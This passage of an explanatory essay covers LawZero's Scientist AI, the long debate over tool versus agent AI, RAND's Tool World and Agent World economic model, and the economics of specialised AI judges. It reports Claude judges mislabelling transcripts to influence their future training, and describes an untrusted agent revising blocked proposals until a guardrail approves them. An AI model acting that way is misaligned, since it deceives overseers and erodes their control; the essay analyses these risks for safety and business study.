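One of the doubts Wiblin put to Bengio was that the leading companies would already be investing in Scientist AI if it could be more capable than current models, as Bengio believes. Bengio answered that the companies didn't really understand the idea, partly because LawZero had not yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept them focused on small improvements to existing methods. He expects a model that learns the causes behind its data to cope better with unfamiliar situations. This is plausible, but the comparison between small models would be much better evidence than either side's view of what companies ought to be doing.

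Cost is another obstacle. LawZero wants to reuse current network designs, training methods and much of the same text, so Bengio argues that Scientist AI need not cost more than an ordinary model of the same size. But he told Wiblin that training a frontier model from scratch would take billions of dollars from companies, governments or philanthropists. The new government money is enough for substantial experiments but not for a frontier model.

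Compared with ordinary training, the design also adds the work of converting an enormous body of text into labelled statements, and the Explainer adds computation whenever the system uses it. Without a full implementation, nobody knows how much extra work and computation this would take.

Critics also worry that AI is advancing too fast for Scientist AI to arrive in time to matter. In January 2026, Bengio told Goldman that it could be ready in "a reasonable number of years", soon enough to have an effect. When Wiblin raised the problem in April, Bengio argued that even a 1% chance of human extinction would justify trying, and that relying entirely on monitoring and patching current systems would be foolish. These are good reasons to fund the research alongside other approaches, but they don't make it more likely to succeed.

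Using the predictor as a guardrail could ease the problem, because it could monitor other companies' agents without replacing them. It would still need to model those agents' actions well enough to predict harm. A small predictor might estimate its uncertainty accurately and still block so many harmless actions that nobody would want to use it.

### How a predictor becomes part of an agent

A predictor without goals can provide the intelligence for a system that has them. Suppose a company's server has crashed, and a scaffold asks the predictor about three possible responses:

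| Action | Probability of fixing the server | Probability of serious data loss |
|---|---|---|
| Restart it | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| Erase it and reinstall the software | 0.95 | 0.080 |
| Wait for a technician | 0.40 | 0.0005 |

The scaffold's code might choose the action most likely to fix the server, provided that the probability of data loss is below 0.01. The scaffold would then restart the server, add the result to the context, and query the predictor about the next step. The system as a whole is agentic because it chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. The predictor would return the same probabilities if the code chose the action *least* likely to work.

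The advantage is that people can read the goal and the safety limit in the code. Bengio and colleagues would also let a scaffold search databases or run programs, as long as it uses the results as evidence and doesn't train the predictor to influence the world through them. This is their answer to the objection that a useful AI system has to act.

A readable goal can still be dangerous. If gaining access to more servers would make success more likely, an honest predictor will give that action a higher probability of success, and a scaffold that maximises success will favour it unless the definition of harm rules it out. The scaffold's search can also turn up harmful actions that the predictor wrongly rates as safe. If the predictor makes this mistake for one in every 1,000 harmful actions, a scaffold that considers 5,000 of them will find about five that pass. If those actions also look effective,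 the scaffold will tend to choose one of them, even though nothing in the predictor is trying to cause harm.

An untrusted agent that proposes actions to a Scientist AI guardrail creates a similar problem. The agent can keep revising a blocked proposal until the guardrail approves it, so the scaffold would have to limit repeated attempts or treat them as a warning sign. Bengio and colleagues note that such a combined system may be agentic even if its predictor is not.

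In the longer term, LawZero plans to turn the predictor itself into an agent. Bengio told Wiblin that developers could ask it how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, then derive a policy from its answers. He believes the same mathematics can provide similar guarantees for a modified form of training. The July paper doesn't prove this, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as current research. The training would need care, because rewarding the predictor for the results of its actions would bring back the pressure towards hidden goals that the design is meant to remove.

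## Why do companies build general assistants and agents instead of narrow tools?

LawZero plans to turn its predictor into an agent eventually, and the large AI companies already sell agents. People have argued since at least 2011 about whether AI could stay a tool that only advises. The debate was first about safety, but much of it is now about what customers will pay for.

### A tool that plans and a person who acts

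In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed the Singularity Institute, a charity that wanted to make future AI agents safe by giving them the right goals. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he objected that the institute had overlooked a safer design. He proposed that even an AI far more intelligent than people could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user to decide whether to drive it.

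In this proposal, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The tool then explains that action to a person, while the agent carries it out. A programmer who can separate the calculation from the action can leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky thought that almost all existing software allowed this, and saw no reason to expect such a tool to deceive its user.

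The proposal fits a route planner better than a language model. Programmers write a route planner's scoring rule, but a language model's scores come from training, which may have biased them. The Claude judges could only return a label, and they still mislabelled some transcripts to influence future training.

People may also turn a tool into an agent themselves. In a comment on Karnofsky's essay, a system administrator said they routinely write a program that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible.

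Stuart Armstrong argued that a good planning tool would recommend turning itself into an agent. Suppose a company asks a tool for the best way to cut its delivery costs with the resources it has. Those resources include the tool, which may plan better and faster than any employee, so the best plan may be to let the tool run the deliveries. The tool could reach this answer by correct calculation, without any desire for power. The plan might not mention autonomy at all. It could have staff consult the tool about every decision, which would have much the same effect.

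Armstrong's argument depends on what the company asks for. If the company scores plans with a large enough penalty for losing human oversight, a different plan may score highest. The argument also doesn't apply to an evaluator that only marks whether an answer is correct, because it has no plan to recommend. It could apply to an evaluator that ranks business plans, if plans that give AI more control do have higher expected profits.

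### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) gave a different reason to doubt that general agents would take over. Customers want particular services, such as translation, spacecraft design or medical care, and no single service needs every ability. Developers could build a system for each service and automate the work of creating new ones. Together, these systems could do everything a general agent could, but none of them would need broad goals.

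Drexler calls this model "comprehensive AI services". It would let developers test each part separately, reuse parts that work, and have independently built systems check one another. For example, one system could propose a plan, and an evaluator from another developer could look for flaws.

Drexler also expected people to keep control of major decisions. A manager with excellent advice could choose from a short list of options in moments, so handing over the final choice would save little time and add risk. But he thought someone would probably build general agents anyway, unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want to.

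The weakest part of this account was its view of how developers would build the services. Drexler asked why anyone would expect a compelling advantage from training one system on radically different tasks. Language models soon turned out to have such an advantage, because the tasks can share most of the cost. Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to train and $1 million to adapt to each service, while a separate model for one service costs $50 million. For 10 services, separate models are cheaper, at $500 million compared with $1.01 billion. For 100 services, they cost $5 billion and the general model costs $1.1 billion. The general model is cheaper for 21 or more services.

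In 2023 Drexler accepted that language models had significantly weakened the argument against putting broad abilities into one system. Other parts of Drexler's account have held up better, including the claim that a system can know a great deal about the world and still safely do a narrow job, such as translation. Developers have followed this pattern commercially by making several decision-only judges from a general Qwen model, though that doesn't show the judges are safe.

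### Why agents might earn more and learn faster

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, makes an economic argument for agents and another about how they learn. The economic argument is that a person who must approve every action limits how fast the whole system can go. If the person accounts for a share h of the total time, and AI makes the rest k times faster, the overall speed-up is

S = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / k)

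Under Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how fast the whole process can get. If a person accounts for half the time and AI makes the other half ten times faster, the process speeds up by a factor of 1.8. Even an instant AI could only double the speed. As AI improves, the human step takes up a larger share of the total time, and the case for removing it gets stronger.

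Human input may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", human players work with chess programs. At first, strong players chose most moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Later they mainly chose among the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human errors, including clicking the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Gwern adds that customers usually want an outcome, not advice about it. Someone who asks for directions wants to get somewhere, and would prefer not to have to drive. This explains why people would pay more for an agent, but it is a weaker argument against narrow evaluators. A company that wants to block spam can have ordinary code delete whatever a classifier flags. Nobody has to approve each deletion, and the classifier doesn't need to choose actions or have goals for the inbox.

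The learning argument is that a system learns more from the same amount of data if it can choose the data. Suppose an evaluator has to find a pass mark between 0 and 1, to within 0.001. With randomly chosen examples, it needs on the order of 1,000 labels. If it can choose which scores to have labeled, it can start with 0.5 to find out which half contains the pass mark, then try the middle of that half, and so on, narrowing the range to 1/1,024 after ten labels.

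A system that chooses actions can also produce new data. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that no person had recorded. A system can also choose to use more computation on hard questions than on easy ones.

Gwern gives a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can decline to act when acting doesn't help. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, but real agents don't always get this right. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did worse at judging AJ-Bench's file tasks with tools than without them.

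Many of Gwern's examples also involve choices inside the computation, such as which part of an image to examine or how large a training step to take. These examples are good evidence that flexible systems learn better, but a system can make such choices without preferring any outcome in the outside world. The pass-mark example would work just as well if a fixed program picked the questions.

### Where does an agent's ability come from?

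Barak (2023), in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, accepts that agents are useful but argues that they can get most of their intelligence from a non-agentic model. In Barak's comparison, a GPT model is a general problem-solver that supplies intelligence to an agent, as a forklift supplies strength to its driver. The agent can be a person or another AI system. Developers can even make the agent from the model itself, through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or a prompt.

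A model can learn to predict trillions of tokens from existing text, whereas an agent gathers experience more slowly because it has to act and wait for the result. Barak estimated that roughly 99.9% of the computation for GPT-3.5 went into prediction and the rest into making the predictor a useful chatbot. If most of the computation goes into prediction, agents with different aims could share one predictor, and no agent would be much more intelligent than its rivals simply because it was an agent.

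The balance has since shifted towards Gwern's view. In December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek said that it had used more than 10% as much computation on the later training stages of its V3.2 model as on pretraining. Pretraining still took far more computation, but the later stages' share was about a hundred times the one in Barak's estimate.

Earlier comparisons of judges support both Gwern and Barak. GPT-5.6 judged most JudgeBench pairs correctly without reasoning, but choosing how much to compute helped it with the hard cases, where people most need a strong judge. Tools helped GPT-5 mini in AJ-Bench, as Gwern would predict, but Gemini 3 Pro without tools still beat GPT-5 mini with them, which fits Barak's view that the underlying model matters more.

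These results concern judging, but on longer jobs demand clearly favours agents. METR, which measures AI abilities, reported in November 2026 that public models succeeded about half the time on some software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour, although the newer tasks are harder. An employer who had to approve every step of a 27-hour job would lose much of the benefit of delegating it.

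Companies have been open about wanting to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book that argues against building superintelligent AI, collects statements from 2025. That year, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman predicted that agents might "join the workforce" before the year ended, Microsoft devoted its developer conference to the "age of AI agents", and Google announced agents that learn a task by being shown it once. The page says companies build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. The statements show what the companies meant to sell, but not whether agents were more profitable than simpler products.

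### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

The most detailed estimate of what agents might be worth comes from *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND. It simulates the whole economy from 2025 to 2045 in two extreme futures. In Tool World, AI only helps people. In Agent World, AI systems can replace workers and researchers, and companies can make more of these systems by buying more computers.

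The two worlds have different formulas for economic output:

Tool World: Y = K^α · (A · L)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α · (A · (L + ω · M))^(1−α)

Y is output, K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, and L is the number of human workers. M is the number of AI agents, and ω is how many workers each agent is worth, between 1 and 10. The constant α is 0.35.

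Suppose an economy has 100 workers and adds 20 agents, each worth five workers. Effective labour doubles from 100 to 200. With the same capital and technology, output rises by a factor of 2^0.65, or about 57%.

Agents also speed up research, which raises A over time. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, while in Agent World, each AI researcher does the work of 1 to 20 human researchers. New ideas become harder to find as knowledge grows, so maintaining the same rate of progress takes more research effort in both worlds.

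Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities:

| Scenario | Average annual growth | Median annual growth | Average output in 2045, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's economy was 3.55 times the size of Tool World's by 2045. A few runs with explosive growth pull this average up. At the median growth rates, 20 years of compounding would make Agent World only about 1.65 times as large:

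(1.046 / 1.020)^20 ≈ 1.65

The gains also depended on what share of researchers were agents. Growth improved only slightly when agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, but when they made up at least 90%, Agent World was growing at least 25 percentage points a year faster than Tool World by 2045. The results depended most on how many agents a given amount of computing hardware could run, which nobody knows.

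Much of the difference follows from how the model defines the two worlds. Only in Agent World can the workforce grow faster than the population. Tools help ordinary workers only indirectly, through new technology, so a program that let one clerk handle twice as many claims would not directly raise output. The model also favors Agent World by assuming that agents are perfect substitutes for people, that nobody suffers from the transition, and that agents have already been made safe. Sytsma describes the result as an upper bound, not a forecast, and notes that studies of current AI mostly find that it complements human workers, as in Tool World.

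Tool World still came out ahead in about 2% of runs, when agents were few and inefficient. In the published equations, human researchers get the productivity boost from AI tools only in Tool World, so an Agent World with hardly any agents starts at a disadvantage.

Sytsma also calculates that Tool World's safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the annual output of 2025 to make up for the lost growth, depending on how much society dislikes risk. That is little to give up to avoid a disaster that could end civilisation, if the risk is at all substantial. But a company that chooses to sell tools would lose revenue now, while everyone would share the benefit of the avoided disaster. The model doesn't include competing companies or countries, so it can't measure how strongly this would affect their decisions.

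### What a specialised judge has to earn back

A business that wants an evaluator faces the same choice on a smaller scale. It can pay for a general model each time it needs a verdict, or pay upfront for a specialised judge that costs less to run.

The developer of a narrow judge must pay upfront for thousands of labelled examples. It also needs separate validation cases, marked by people who know the subject, and engineers to train and maintain the judge. Since trained judges become less accurate on answers from newer models, the developer may have to repeat some of this work every year. The supplier of a general model spreads such costs over millions of customers, but a judge for marine insurance claims, for example, might have only a few dozen.

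The specialised judge breaks even after N thousand judgments, where

N = F / (p − c − m · e)

Building and testing the specialised judge costs F. Per 1,000 judgments, the general model costs p and the specialised judge costs c. The specialised judge makes m more mistakes per 1,000 judgments than the general model, and each mistake costs e. If p − c − me is zero or negative, the specialised judge never pays for itself.

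Suppose a company builds a judge that lasts one year. It buys 10,000 labelled examples at $3 each and 2,000 validation cases at $10 each, and spends $50,000 on engineering, for a total of $100,000. Suppose also that the judge costs $0.10 per 1,000 judgments to run and is as accurate as the model it replaces. For the alternatives, Li and colleagues measured costs per 1,000 judgments of $12.18 for GPT-6, $0.39 for GPT-4.1 mini and $0.044 for Jev.

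| Situation | Judgments needed per year to break even |
|---|---|
| Replacing GPT-6 | 8.3 million |
| Replacing GPT-6, with a new judge every six months | 16.6 million |
| Replacing GPT-6 after its price halves | 16.7 million |
| Replacing GPT-6, with 20 customers sharing the judge | 2.0 million for each customer |
| Replacing GPT-4.1 mini | 345 million |
| Replacing Jev | Never |

The 20 customers in the example share the cost of training data and engineering, but each pays $20,000 for validation on its own cases. Because of the shared costs, an outside supplier can succeed where a single company's own project wouldn't.

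Accuracy can matter more than any of these costs. If the specialised judge makes 20 more mistakes per 1,000 than GPT-6, the saving disappears once each mistake costs about $0.60. A wrongly sorted customer message might cost less than that, but a wrongly rejected insurance claim would cost far more. By the same formula, a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the general model can be worthwhile even if it costs more to run.

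A company may not need to build anything. Li and colleagues used about 100 labelled cases to decide when Jev should pass a question to GPT-6. At the $10 price assumed above, those labels would cost $1,000. If the company also saved 59% of GPT-6's fee, as Li and colleagues did on their main test, it would recover the $1,000 after about 139,000 judgments. Cheap general-purpose decision models have therefore increased competition for developers of single-field judges and suppliers of expensive general models.

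### Finance, medicine and law

Companies in several fields have invested in specialised models. In March 2023 the financial information company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model it had trained from scratch on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. The model beat open general models of similar size on financial tasks. Later that year, researchers found that GPT-4, a general model, did better than BloombergGPT on most of the same public finance tests.

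GPT-4 was almost certainly a much larger model, so the comparison isn't a fair test of whether financial training helps. But it does show the commercial risk that a company will spend heavily on a specialised model and find within months that its competitors can rent a better one. Bloomberg's private data would still be valuable, but Bloomberg can supply it to a general model through a prompt or a search tool.

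In medicine, a specialized model led on a set of US medical exam questions, then a general model did, then a specialized one again. Med-PaLM 2, which Google fine-tuned for medicine, answered 86.5% of the questions correctly in 2023. A few months later, Microsoft researchers reached 90.2% with GPT-4 and no fine-tuning, though their method still needed some medical data because the prompts included worked examples chosen from the exam's training questions. In 2024, Google reached 91.1% with Med-Gemini, a medical version of its general Gemini model that could also search the web.

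By then the specialised product was a thin layer on top of a general one. Such a layer may add little, and medical fine-tuning added little to the small Llama model that Sasaki and colleagues tested. Exam questions are also a poor guide to how useful a model is in clinical work, and a hospital may care more about privacy and regulatory approval.

The legal AI company Harvey worked with OpenAI on a custom model trained on US case law. In May 2025, Harvey announced that several general models outperformed its original system on Harvey's own test of legal work, and it began offering models from Anthropic and Google as well. Harvey kept the specialised parts of its business, such as its software for law firms and its tests, and let other companies compete to supply the model.

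Specialised evaluators have stayed more competitive with general models on familiar tasks with plenty of labelled examples. For example, the small reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 still beat GPT-6 on RewardBench.

### What happened to companies that sell evaluators

Larger companies have bought several firms that sold products for checking AI systems. In August 2024, the network company Cisco announced that it would buy Robust Intelligence, which tested AI models and filtered their inputs and outputs. In September 2025, the security company Check Point announced that it would buy Lakera, whose software screens prompts for attacks. Humanloop, which sold tools for evaluating prompts and models, closed its service in 2025 after its team joined Anthropic.

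These deals suggest that tools for checking AI are easier to sell as part of a larger security product or AI platform. They don't show that the products failed, since a sale can be a success for the founders. Tools that are part of a large platform can still be shut down, as OpenAI's decision to discontinue its graders shows.

A technical lead in decision models can disappear quickly. Jev had competitors from Google, OpenAI and others within about two months. Li and colleagues report that the best of 21 decision models with downloadable weights now matches Jev's accuracy. A company that sells only decision models must therefore compete with both free models and suppliers that already have millions of customers.

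### What still favours narrow products

Price matters most to customers who need judgments in bulk. At GPT-6's price, a million judgments cost about $12,000, and an AI developer has to pay again for every new version of its model and every new set of training data. Few would pay that much to remove poor text from a large collection.

Speed matters when a user is waiting for the result. In the timing test by Li and colleagues, 95% of Jev's answers arrived within 0.24 seconds, compared with 3.86 seconds for GPT-6. A chat service that checks each message before displaying it could add a quarter of a second without annoying many users, but they would find four seconds hard to accept. Using Jev first and passing only the uncertain cases to GPT-6 kept most of the speed advantage. In a live test on 510 pairs, the median response took 0.27 seconds with this setup and 2.10 seconds when GPT-6 judged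 every pair.

A narrow output also makes software easier to write, because a program that expects one of three labels doesn't have to handle free-form text. But the verdicts may be no more predictable. When Li and colleagues reversed the order of the two answers in each pair, Jev changed its verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs, or about 5%. GPT-6 was the most stable judge they tested.

Privacy is a reason to run a model on one's own computers. A hospital may not be allowed to send patient records to an outside company, which rules out both Jev and GPT-6. Small judges with downloadable weights are cheap to run locally, and their owner can keep the same version indefinitely. A small general model has the same advantages, because they come from being small and under the owner's control.

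Rules tied to a product's intended purpose can also favour narrow tools, as the US criteria for medical devices do. The European Union's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies, including in instructions and advertising. It places stricter duties on "high-risk" uses, such as marking students' work, screening job applicants, assessing people's credit, and helping a court to interpret the law or apply it to facts.

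An evaluator could do many of these jobs. Restricting its output to one label doesn't make it low-risk, because the law classifies systems by what their verdicts are used for. But the Act exempts some systems in the listed fields if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person's assessment. A program that sorts incoming court documents by type could qualify. A system that profiles individual people, as one that ranks job applicants might, can't use the exemption.

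A provider whose product has a specific purpose knows which risks to test for and what evidence a regulator will want. It can spread the cost of producing that evidence over every customer with the same need, and having done this work may protect it from competitors that offer only a general chatbot.

The same rules give the largest companies a reason to keep selling general systems. The Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. If a customer repurposes a general system that isn't high-risk for a use that is, such as marking exams, the customer takes on the duties of a high-risk provider. A supplier can therefore sell one model to everyone, state that it isn't meant for high-risk uses, and leave whoever builds the narrow product to prove that it works in a school or a court.
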